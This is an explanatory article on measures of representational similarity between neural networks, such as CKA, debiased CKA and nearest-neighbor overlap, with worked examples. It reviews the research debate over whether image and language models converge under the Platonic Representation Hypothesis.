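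Cloos and colleagues also started with random numbers and adjusted them to be more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains, tracking which components of the recordings the numbers reproduced. The largest component appeared first under every measure. When the researchers maximized a version of Procrustes similarity, the smaller components appeared at moderate scores, but with CKA they appeared only when the score was already high. In one set of recordings, the monkeys had to attend to either the color or the motion of moving dots. CKA came close to 1 while a classifier was still worse at identifying which of the two a monkey was attending to from the adjusted numbers than from the recordings.

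The order in which components appear depends partly on the optimization method, so the researchers also searched for which scores could occur together. For the recordings they tested, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA didn't guarantee a high Procrustes similarity. They found no general threshold for "similar". The Procrustes score at which the adjusted numbers contained most of the task information was about 0.5 for one set of recordings and 0.8 for another.

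### Wide layers and few inputs

CKA can also be high for unrelated representations when neither model has extreme inputs. This happens because the diagonal entries of the Gram matrix (each input's inner product with itself) are positive in both models, however the inputs are paired. If the layers spread their variance over many directions and there are few inputs, the inner products between different inputs are small by comparison. Both Gram matrices then consist mostly of their positive diagonals, which makes them similar.

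Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact chance level of linear CKA:

chance level = √(D₁D₂) / (n − 1)

D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two representations, and √(D₁D₂) is their geometric mean. For the cat, dog and truck, the variances were 3 and 1, so the effective dimension is 16/10, or 1.6. Dividing by n − 1 = 2 gives 0.8, the same average we found earlier over all six orders. Two layers with 200 effective dimensions each have a chance level of about 0.20 when compared on 1,024 inputs, and 0.02 on 10,000.

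The number of neurons affects the chance level only through the effective dimension, so a layer of 4,000 neurons whose activations vary mainly in ten directions has a low chance level. This helps in practice, because the effective dimension of trained networks is usually far below their width, as Davari and colleagues note. But differences in effective dimension between layers can distort comparisons. Suppose a layer with 200 effective dimensions is compared on 1,024 inputs with two unrelated layers, one with 50 effective dimensions and the other with 400. The scores average 0.10 and 0.28 respectively, so a researcher looking for the closest match would tend to pick the layer with 400.

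Brain recordings are an extreme case, because experiments are expensive and provide few inputs. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) first compared a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix of random numbers with random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. CKA rose steadily with the number of columns. An approximation they quote for random matrices puts it at about 0.07 with 10 columns, 0.50 with 1,024 and 0.71 with 250,000. They describe the score as driven to its maximum, but by that approximation it gets close to 1 only if both matrices have many more columns than rows (inputs). Islam and colleagues also found that CKA between unrelated clouds of random points grew as they added dimensions.

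Murphy and colleagues then compared two image networks with brain scans of three people looking at 720 pictures, each from a different category. Standard CKA was only slightly higher with the correct pairing than when they shuffled the scans so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, the correct and shuffled pairings gave about the same scores. Without the shuffled control, a reader would have taken these scores as evidence that the networks and the brains responded alike.

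Using more inputs makes CKA scores more stable. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), scores for most versions of CKA stabilized with about 10,000 photographs, ten from each of 1,000 categories. But the RBF kernel with the narrowest bandwidth needed 30,000 because it depends more on fine details of individual images.

### The debiased estimator

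Since the diagonal causes the inflation, the remedy is to remove it. The researcher sets the diagonal entries of each Gram matrix to zero and then centers the rest with slightly different divisors. For two different inputs i and j, the new entry is

kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2))

where kᵢⱼ is the original entry, rᵢ and rⱼ are the sums of rows i and j without the diagonal, and t is the sum of all entries off the diagonal. The diagonal stays at zero. The final score is again the cosine similarity of the two matrices. This is debiased CKA, and it requires at least four inputs. Kornblith and colleagues included it in an updated version of their paper, building on an unbiased estimator of HSIC that statisticians had already developed.

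Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1, and Shi and colleagues prove that its chance level is exactly zero. Scores for individual re-pairings of the inputs still scatter around zero, with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))), or about 0.002 for 720 inputs. In tests by Murphy and colleagues, debiased CKA was near zero for random and shuffled data. It was positive for correctly paired brain scans and reproduced an earlier finding that early visual areas correspond best to a network's early layers and later areas to its later layers. These positive values were small, possibly because there were only 720 images, and the magnetic recordings showed no similarity.

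Debiasing solves the width problem but only part of the problem of extreme inputs. The table shows the scores from both versions for the five-input example, with a sixth input added in one row.

| Models | Standard CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, no extreme input | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Unrelated, one input at 10 in both | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| Unrelated, two inputs at 10 in both | 0.94 | 0.94 |
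| Identical, except one input at 10 in one model | 0.05 | 0.14 |

With five inputs, a value of −0.50 is within ordinary random variation. Debiasing removes the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds the largest entry for a single shared extreme input, so that input no longer produces a high score. But two extreme inputs also have a large inner product with each other, which is off the diagonal, so debiasing keeps it. If two models match perfectly except for one input that is extreme in only one of them, the debiased score still falls to zero as that input moves away from the others, though more slowly than the ordinary score.

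This is consistent with the block structure, which appeared even though Nguyen and colleagues computed their scores with the unbiased estimator, averaging over batches of 256 images to save memory. Debiasing doesn't correct for a group of similar dominant images. It also doesn't change the weighting by variance, so large components still count for more than small ones. Calibrating a score against random re-pairings doesn't necessarily help either, because re-pairing rarely matches up two models' extreme inputs by chance, so a match between them will look significant.

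### One name, several measures

Published CKA scores may also differ because researchers computed them differently. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) examined the code from five papers and needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA. The versions differ in the kernel, the HSIC estimator, and whether the score is the cosine similarity or the corresponding angle, which satisfies the triangle inequality.

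The effect can be large. For the two unrelated models with one shared input at 10, standard CKA is 0.91 and the debiased version is −0.01. Another published estimator, which centers the Gram matrices as usual but then leaves out the diagonal, gives 0.79. Converting the standard score to an angle and rescaling it so that 1 is a perfect match gives 0.72.

No formula converts a standard CKA score to a debiased one without the underlying data, although converting between an angle and its cosine is easy. Cloos and colleagues compared versions of CKA on 100 pairs of artificial datasets, each with 40 inputs and 20 neurons, and found that scores from one version didn't consistently determine scores from another. A CKA of 0.6 in one paper and 0.4 in another may therefore come from equally similar models, unless both papers used the same kernel, estimator and number of inputs.

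## Shared nearest neighbors and the claim that models converge

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap depends only on which inputs each model places closest together, whereas CKA takes account of every pair of inputs, even unrelated ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses nearest-neighbor overlap to argue that neural networks of very different kinds become more alike as they improve.

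### Counting shared neighbors

The researcher first scales each representation to length 1, so that only its direction matters. The next step is to find every input's k nearest neighbors in each model, meaning the k other inputs whose representations have the largest inner products with its own. The number of neighbors that the two models have in common, divided by k, is the score for that input. The overlap is the average over all n inputs:

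overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here A(i) and B(i) are the sets of neighbors of input i in the two models, and |A(i) ∩ B(i)| is the number of inputs in both sets.

Suppose two models each have a layer with two neurons, and a researcher runs both on five photographs. After scaling, every representation is a point on a circle, so an angle describes it, and a smaller angle between two points means a larger inner product. With k = 2, the neighbors are:

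| Photograph | Angle in A | Neighbors in A | Angle in B | Neighbors in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0° | dog, horse | 0° | horse, dog | 2 |
| dog | 10° | cat, horse | 50° | truck, horse | 1 |
| horse | 25° | dog, cat | 10° | cat, dog | 2 |
| truck | 90° | car, horse | 70° | dog, car | 1 |
| car | 110° | truck, horse | 105° | truck, dog | 1 |

The models share 7 of 10 neighbors, so the overlap is 0.7.

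Under random re-pairing, each neighbor in one model's list also appears in the other's with probability k/(n − 1), so this is the chance level. It is 0.5 for the five photographs and about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. Unlike the chance level of standard CKA, it doesn't depend on how many directions the activations vary in.

The overlap depends heavily on the choice of k. With k = 1, the same two models have an overlap of 0.2, which is below the chance level of 0.25. With k = 3, they have an overlap of 1, against a chance level of 0.75. When k reaches n − 1, every list contains all the other inputs, so any two models score 1. An overlap therefore means little unless the researcher also reports k and n.

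The terminology is not settled either. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that "mutual nearest neighbors" can also mean two points that are each in the other's list. Huh and colleagues divide the number of shared neighbors by k in their formula, but their table of measures describes the score as intersection over union, which divides by the number of different inputs in the two lists together. If two models share 2 of 10 neighbors, the formula gives 0.2 and intersection over union gives 2/18, or about 0.11.

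### The hypothesis and the test on vision models

Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text), are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this comparison, images and text are shadows of the same reality. If a text model and an image model both recover that reality, they should agree on, for example, how similar an apple is to an orange.

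"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. The second is that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. The third is that networks favor simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly.

Their first experiment compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of scenes, with k = 10. To measure capability, they trained simple classifiers on each model's representations for 19 image tasks. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 percent of the best performance among the 78. They grouped the models by how many tasks each solved and averaged the overlap within each group. The groups that solved more tasks had higher overlap, though the paper shows these averages only in a chart.

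The mix of models could explain part of this trend. Sixty-one of the 78 were convolutional networks. One of these was untrained, and most of the others were each trained on a different dataset, often of synthetic images. Weak models with such different training could be expected to have little in common. The other 17 were vision Transformers, including the largest models in the collection, and some of these were fine-tuned versions of others, so they weren't independent. The vision Transformers seem likely to dominate the capable groups, so the high overlap there may partly reflect shared architecture and ancestry.

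### Language models against vision models

The second experiment is more surprising because the models had learned from different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave each image to a vision model and its caption to a language model, then checked whether the neighbors of the image were the same items as the neighbors of its caption, again with k = 10. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were Transformers of various sizes that had learned by classifying images, by two methods that need no labels (MAE and DINOv2), or by matching images with captions (CLIP).

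Better language models had higher overlap with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language ability was measured as one minus the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of web text. Better vision models also had higher overlap with the language models. CLIP had the highest overlap, as expected for a model that learned from captions, but its overlap fell after fine-tuning on image classification.

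The highest score was about 0.16, which means that an image and its caption shared only 1.6 of their 10 neighbors on average. That is still about 16 times the chance level. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the models. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison with millions of images in *Back into Plato's Cave*.

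These scores also depend on the choice of representations. A language model produces one vector per token at each layer, and Huh and colleagues averaged these vectors over each caption. Using only the last token gave no strong signal. The researchers then compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

Taking the highest score among many layer pairs raises the score that unrelated models would get, and the increase is larger for deeper models because they have more pairs. For neighbor overlap this effect is small. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, two unrelated layers would have an expected overlap of about 0.01, and the measured overlap would typically differ from that by about 0.001, so the highest of a thousand such pairs should stay below 0.02.

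Captions leave out much of what an image contains, which may limit how high the overlap can go. Huh and colleagues tested this on another set of images by having a language model shorten detailed descriptions to various lengths, and found that longer versions gave higher overlap. They add that some information may not carry over between images and text at all, such as what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their mathematical argument for convergence strictly applies only when each kind of data preserves all the information about the underlying events.

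"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" lists other limits too. It reports that fields such as robotics had not shown the same convergence, and that systems built for one narrow task may never converge. Researchers may also be making models alike by aiming for human-like behavior and choosing designs that suit the available hardware.

Shi and colleagues note that the idealized version of the argument for convergence implies that the distances between inputs match across models, whereas overlap only measures whether each input has the same nearest neighbors. Two models could have an overlap of 1 even if most of their distances differ, a possibility that *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tests directly.

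### Why they didn't use CKA

Huh and colleagues began with CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose because it also measures whether two models agree on exactly how similar unrelated items are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and that agreement may not matter.

That argument is reasonable, but changing the measure after a weak first result is a reason for caution. If researchers try enough measures, one may show a trend by chance. The researchers disclosed the change and reported results for several alternatives. On the 78 vision models, most of the measures gave very similar results. For language and vision, the results depended more on the measure and on how the vision model was trained, so the second experiment is less robust than the first.

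They also defined a hybrid, centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA), which restricts CKA to neighbors. Let K̄ᵢⱼ be the inner product of inputs i and j in the first model, minus the average inner product of input i with all inputs, and let L̄ᵢⱼ be the same quantity in the second model. Then:

CKNNA = Σ K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

The numerator sums over the pairs in which j is one of i's k nearest neighbors in both models. Each sum in the denominator covers all the neighbor pairs of one model. If every neighbor pair had the same value, CKNNA would equal the neighbor overlap. If k is large enough to include all the other inputs, CKNNA is essentially CKA.

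This let them move gradually from one measure to the other on the Wikipedia data. The trend with language ability was unclear when k was close to 1,024 and became clearer as k decreased. They divided the scores by their standard deviation before plotting, so the plot shows how consistent the trend was but not how large.

CKNNA scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula with the same name that uses only the shared neighbors in the denominator as well as the numerator. With that version, two models that share just one neighbor per input can score 1.

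### Extreme inputs and the dot product

Moving one input should barely affect neighbor overlap, because that input should enter or leave only a few neighbor lists. But Soares and colleagues found that doing so can change the overlap a lot when researchers skip the scaling step and use the raw dot product (inner product) instead of a distance.

One experiment compared 1,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube with a copy in which 2 percent of the points had been moved far away in random directions. Another did the same with a vision Transformer's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Neighbor overlap, CKNNA and CKA all fell to almost zero, although 98 percent of the points hadn't moved.

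The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so a very long vector has a large dot product with everything on its side of the origin. Suppose one input is at (1, 0), a second is nearby at (0.9, 0.1), and an extreme input is at (50, 50). The first input has a dot product of 0.9 with the second and 50 with the extreme one, so the extreme input counts as its nearest neighbor despite being 70 units away. The same happens to many other inputs, and the extreme input displaces a true neighbor from each of their lists.

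A single extreme input, however, takes only one place in each neighbor list, so it can lower the overlap by at most about 1/k, or 0.1 for k = 10. It takes several extreme inputs to destroy the score. The cube test had 20, and on average about half of them would be on the same side as any given input, enough to fill its ten places. With k = 1, one extreme input can displace the only neighbor of every input on its side.

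Using ordinary straight-line distance fixes this problem, because an extreme input is then far from everything. With it, Soares and colleagues found that both neighbor measures stayed close to 1. Scaling every representation to length 1 also solves the problem of long vectors. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their dot product, so distance and dot product give the same neighbors. Huh and colleagues scaled their representations, so this failure doesn't undermine their published scores.

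Even with straight-line distance, one input can become a close neighbor of nearly all the others. In the 50-dimensional cube, two random points are typically about 2.9 units apart, but each is only about 2.0 units from the center, so this would happen to an input that moved to the center.

### Comparing distances by their order

Soares and colleagues propose two measures that limit the influence of any single input, whichever distance the researcher uses. The triplet similarity index (TSI) is the share of triplets of inputs for which both models place the same one of two inputs closer to the third. The five photographs form 30 such triplets and the models agree on 22, so TSI is 0.73. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) instead compares the distance between two inputs with the distance between two others. If one of two distant clusters shrinks, every triplet can keep its order while some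 quadruplets change, so QSI can detect a difference that TSI does not.

For unrelated representations, both indices average 0.5 if ties are rare, regardless of the number of inputs or neurons. Extreme inputs can affect only the comparisons that include them. When 20 of 1,000 inputs move, 94 percent of triplets contain none of them, so TSI between the original and the altered version can't fall below 0.94. The measured scores stayed at about 0.94.

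Without ties, TSI is at most a weighted average of the neighbor overlaps for k from 1 to n − 2, with weights proportional to k. For the photographs, this limit is (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 1)/6, or 0.77. TSI equals 1 exactly when all of these overlaps are 1.

A random sample of about 18,400 triplets is enough to estimate TSI to within 0.01 with 95 percent probability, however many inputs there are. When Soares and colleagues compared vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, both indices rose during training but stayed below 1.

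The disadvantage of TSI is that it gives the most weight to large neighborhoods. In a varied set of inputs, most triplets contain barely related items, and Huh and colleagues chose nearest neighbors to exclude such comparisons. Two models could agree on every input's ten nearest neighbors and still have a modest TSI, because those neighbors appear in only a small share of the triplets.

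## The image and caption models scored again

Two groups rechecked the image-and-caption experiment in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, kept the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and corrected the scores for chance. Neighbor overlap still rose with language ability, but much of the trend in CKA disappeared. Koepke and colleagues kept neighbor overlap as their measure, searched for neighbors in far more data, and found that the overlap between images and captions almost vanished. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that both results depend partly on how the researchers set up the comparison.

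The models in these studies are fairly old. The language models that Gröger and colleagues rescored (BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) date from 2022 and 2023, and the largest has 65 billion weights. Shi and colleagues used the same families plus Pythia, also from 2023. Koepke and colleagues added 36 newer models, but the newest are open models from 2025, such as Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. None of the three groups tested a closed commercial language model or one from 2026.

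### The best of many layer pairs

Huh and colleagues kept the highest score among all pairs of layers, because nobody knows in advance which layers should correspond. This favors deeper models, which have more pairs to choose from. A 12-layer image model forms 288 pairs with a 24-layer language model and 960 with an 80-layer one.

Gröger and colleagues show that for unrelated models the expected maximum is at most

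μ + Cσ√(ln M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ describes how much individual scores scatter around it, M is the number of layer pairs and C is a constant. The square root of the logarithm grows slowly. Going from 288 pairs to 960 raises it by only about 10 percent, from 2.38 to 2.62. For debiased CKA on 1,024 inputs, the scatter is only about 0.001, so luck alone adds very little to the best score, as with neighbor overlap.

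With standard CKA, the search also tends to select layers with many effective dimensions, because their chance level is higher. Larger models usually have more and wider layers, so the two effects add up.

Gröger and colleagues tested the effect of depth on its own with artificial models whose layers contained only random numbers. The best CKA score was higher with 128 layers per model than with 2, even though the layers were unrelated in both cases. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum didn't solve the problem. If each unrelated pair has a 5 percent chance of passing its own test, about 800 of the 16,384 pairs in two 128-layer models will pass, and the maximum will be the highest score among those.

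### Calibrating the maximum

Their solution is to put the search itself through the chance test:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the correct pairing of images and captions, and keep the maximum.
2. Randomly re-pair the images and captions, using the same re-pairing for every layer, and compute the maximum again.
3. Repeat the second step 200 times.
4. Sort all 201 maxima, including the real one, from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the 191st, so that about 5 percent of the values lie above it.
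5. Rescale the real maximum so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

calibrated score = max(0, (observed − τ) / (1 − τ))

If the best layer pair scores 0.40 and the threshold is 0.20, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.25. If the observed score is below the threshold, the calibrated score is 0. The same procedure works for a single pair of layers, which needs no search, and for any measure with a known maximum.

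Calibration guarantees that two unrelated models get a score above 0 at most 5 percent of the time. The guarantee holds only if every re-pairing is equally plausible when the models are unrelated. If the inputs come in groups, such as several frames from each of many videos, the re-pairing has to keep the groups intact.

The guarantee applies to one pair of models at a time. It doesn't ensure that a large model with a calibrated score of 0.3 is more similar than a small one with a score of 0.2, and Shi and colleagues later found a problem with such comparisons.

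### What calibration changed

Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to all 204 pairings of 17 image models with 12 language models. For each measure, they computed the correlation between a pair's score and the language model's rank by ability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
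| Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Neighbor overlap hardly changed because its chance level is about 0.01 for every layer of every model, so calibration subtracts nearly the same small amount everywhere. The chance level of CKA varies widely in this experiment, where the widest language model has eight times as many neurons per layer as there are inputs.

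They conclude that after calibration CKA shows no systematic increase with model size. That is a little strong, because the correlation of 0.45, though much weaker than 0.86, is still positive.

They also checked whether models agree on the distances between neighbors, using CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which responds mainly to inputs that are close together. After calibration, this measure showed no alignment between images and captions. Image and language models therefore seem to agree on which inputs are neighbors, but not on how near those neighbors are. Comparing video models with the same language models gave a similar result, though neighbor overlap rose clearly with language ability only for the two larger video models.

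Gröger and colleagues therefore propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker one, named after Plato's student Aristotle, which states that models converge to shared local neighborhood relationships. Models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbors, so evidence for the weaker hypothesis doesn't count against the stronger one. The case against the Platonic hypothesis depends on the loss of the CKA trend.

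### How calibration can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself could have removed that trend. Suppose the best CKA score with an image model is 0.40 for a small language model and 0.46 for a large one. If their thresholds are 0.20 and 0.34, the calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.18, so the large model now has the lower score.

This can happen because the threshold closely follows the highest chance level among all pairs of layers. That level comes from the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers that gave the best real score. As models grow, the highest chance level can rise faster than the best score. Neighbor overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers, as does debiased CKA, whose chance level is always zero.

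Shi and colleagues repeated the calibration in four families of language models. For each family, they computed the rank correlation between model size and the best CKA score, averaged over the 17 image models.

| Family | Number of weights | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
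| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the best score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size and the threshold rose by 0.0063. In the other three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the best score. The trends for neighbor overlap and debiased CKA changed by 0.06 or less in every family.

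Shi and colleagues then avoided the search by using a layer chosen in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end. In all four families, the trend in calibrated CKA with model size at these layers had the same direction as before. They conclude that whether models converge in their overall arrangement of inputs is still an open question.

This is a serious objection, but the reversal on LLaMA-1 is weak evidence on its own. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant, and the larger models were also deeper and wider. Some of Shi and colleagues' advance predictions also failed. They expected calibration to weaken the trend in Pythia, but it barely did. They also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it still reversed, to −0.88. So the mismatch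 between the layers that set the score and the layers that set the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

Their results also depend on a more basic choice, whether to cap extreme activations. Huh and colleagues capped them at the 95th percentile before scaling each representation to length 1. With the cap, the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the model were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap, after subtracting the average score under random re-pairing. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Neither trend is very secure, because both change direction with a routine preprocessing step.

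### Searching for neighbors among millions of inputs

Koepke and colleagues questioned the part of the evidence that had survived calibration. In a collection of only 1,024 items, an image's ten nearest neighbors may not be very close to it, so two models can share neighbors because the collection has no closer matches. In a larger collection, an image model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. The two models' neighbors would then differ even though both matches are reasonable.

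Koepke and colleagues looked up neighbors for the same 1,024 items as before, but enlarged the pool from which the neighbors came, first to 1 million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. They removed duplicates so that copies of the same picture wouldn't produce easy matches. The image model was DINOv2, and the language model was OpenLLaMA with 3 billion weights.

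When the pool grew from its original size to 15 million items, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. The 0.008 overlap is still about 12,000 times the chance level of 10 in 15 million. But Koepke and colleagues argue that this ratio isn't the right test of convergence, since two models with the same representation would share all their neighbors however large the pool.

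They also ran several checks on the result:

- Two models of the same kind kept much more of their overlap. With k = 1 and pools of up to 1 million, two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and two sizes of DINOv2 between 0.35 and 0.45. DINOv2 and CLIP, which come from different developers, had a lower but still fairly stable overlap.
- Choosing the best pair of layers again for each pool size didn't prevent the fall.
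- Replacing the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 480 words raised the overlap but didn't prevent the fall either.
- Larger versions of both models and language models from other families gave the same pattern.

Next, they set k to 1 percent of the pool, which gives 10 neighbors among 1,024 items and 10,000 among a million. The overlap then stayed about the same at every pool size. In the pool of 1 million, the trend with language ability disappeared with k = 10 but came back with k = 10,000.

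This affects how to read Gröger and colleagues' result. They define a local neighborhood as the nearest 1 percent of the inputs, which in a varied set of Wikipedia images might include anything on roughly the same subject. Koepke and colleagues therefore interpret the surviving overlap as agreement on broad categories and find no convergence in the finer arrangement.

They add that the original Wikipedia captions are too short to show how much image and language models have in common. When they replaced the 1,024 captions with machine-written descriptions of increasing length, calibrated CKA between images and text rose from 0.66 to 0.82, and RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64. The gains leveled off at about 250 words. The original captions scored lower than any of these descriptions, so the calibrated scores of Gröger and colleagues probably understate how similar the models are.

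### A fixed number of neighbors is a moving scale

Shi and colleagues don't dispute the fall in overlap but point out that 0.135 and 0.008 measure agreement at different scales. An item's ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1 percent of 1,024 items, but the closest 0.00007 percent of 15 million. Adding data while keeping k fixed at ten therefore tests whether models agree on finer distinctions, so at least part of the fall comes from the change of scale.

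On COCO, another set of captioned photographs, the median overlap between image and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. Each doubling of the number of inputs multiplied the overlap by about 0.67. The factor was about 0.86 for two image models and about 0.99 for two Pythia models that differed only in seed. It would be 0.5 for unrelated models. When k was the same fraction of the inputs, the scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by no more than 4 percent.

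These measurements fit those of Koepke and colleagues, who also say that a fixed k becomes a finer test as the pool grows. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis. The Pythia results show that a finer scale doesn't have to lower the score, so the fall reveals a real difference between image and language models in how they arrange similar items. But the fall gives no reason to think that the original score of about 0.13 was a mistake, because the two scores measure similarity at different scales. The scale depends on both k and the pool size, so a study that reports only k doesn't fully specify it.

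### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the rise in overlap has continued. They used 55 language models, 19 from the original study and 36 newer ones, and four sizes of DINOv2. They went back to the original 1,024 pairs with k = 10. For each of six language benchmarks, they fitted a straight line relating overlap to benchmark score in the 19 older models, then used it to predict the overlap of the newer ones.

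They judged the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no more accurate than using the new models' average for each one. A negative value means the line did worse than that average.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R², 19 older models | R², 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | everyday situations | 0.75 | 0.30 |
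| ARC | science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | logic | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continued on the two benchmarks closest to what language models learn in training, but not on the other four. Newer models that beat the strongest of the original 19 on those four didn't have higher overlap with DINOv2. Fine-tuning for chat or reasoning doesn't explain this, because newer models without it also departed from the trend. With calibrated CKA and calibrated RSA, the trend's predictions failed on all six benchmarks.

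A negative R² shows only that the old line predicts badly, so the overlap could still be rising, but more slowly. The lines for MMLU, LogiQA2 and GSM8K also fitted the older models poorly, so they were unlikely to predict well. Smoothed curves are better evidence of a plateau because they don't assume a straight line. Koepke and colleagues drew these curves for CKA and RSA, and the curves flattened over the range of the newer models.

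The image model may also limit the overlap. Huh and colleagues expected image and language models to become more alike as both improved, but only the language models improved in this test. Koepke and colleagues leave testing improvements in both to future work.

### Several captions for one image

The original data paired each image with one caption, although many captions could describe the same image. To see how much this matters, Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 12 generated images for each caption and another with 11 generated captions for each real image. They began with one match per item and added the rest step by step.

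With k = 10, neighbor overlap fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as the number of images grew, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as the number of captions grew. CKA and RSA hardly changed on the same representations. CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as images were added.

The way they counted neighbors explains most of the fall. When a caption has 12 images, the ten nearest neighbors of one image can all be other images of the same caption. The language model has a single representation for that caption, and a caption can't be its own neighbor, so its ten neighbors must be different captions. The two lists then have nothing in common, however well the models agree. Koepke and colleagues accept that this is a limitation of the measure and not evidence that the models differ. The limitation still matters in practice because real collections contain many such repeats. In the Wikipedia data, about a quarter of the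 images had more than one caption before the researchers removed duplicates.

### Other evaluation data

The mix of inputs can change the score even when the number of inputs and the models stay the same. Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of image models on ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Neighbor overlap ranged from 0.48 to 0.68 across pairs with one photograph per class, and from 0.73 to 0.82 with twenty. When an image has 19 others of its class in the set, its ten nearest neighbors in nearly every model come from those 19, so the overlap is high. When it has none, all ten neighbors come from other classes, and they vary more from model to model.

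*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* examines this on a larger scale, with 64 image models and 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, textures and medical images. The researchers computed linear CKA for every pair of models on each dataset. They checked whether the most similar pairs on one dataset were also the most similar on another.

How well the pattern of similarities carried over from one dataset to another depended mainly on how the models were trained. It carried over fairly well for models trained without labels, and less well for those trained to classify images or match them with text. Architecture and size made little difference. Pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity were stable across datasets, while those in the middle varied most. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel and RSA gave similar results, so the variation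 doesn't come from one particular measure.

For this reason, some researchers now compare language models on several datasets. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) covers 23 open models and gives each pair a separate CKA score on general text, on two sets of math problems and on questions that test truthfulness. The image-and-caption trends discussed here have had no comparable test. Gröger, Koepke and Shi and their colleagues all measured them on images and captions from Wikipedia.

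## Why distances, neighbors and rankings give different verdicts

Two models can have a CKA of almost 1 and not one nearest neighbor in common. Suppose each has a layer with a single neuron, and a researcher runs both on six inputs, p to u:

| Input | p | q | r | s | t | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| Activation in model B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 103 | 101 |

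With one neuron per layer, CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows, which is 0.999. But the input nearest to p is q in model A and r in model B, and the other five inputs also have different nearest neighbors in the two models. With k = 1, the neighbor overlap is therefore 0, below the 0.2 expected by chance.

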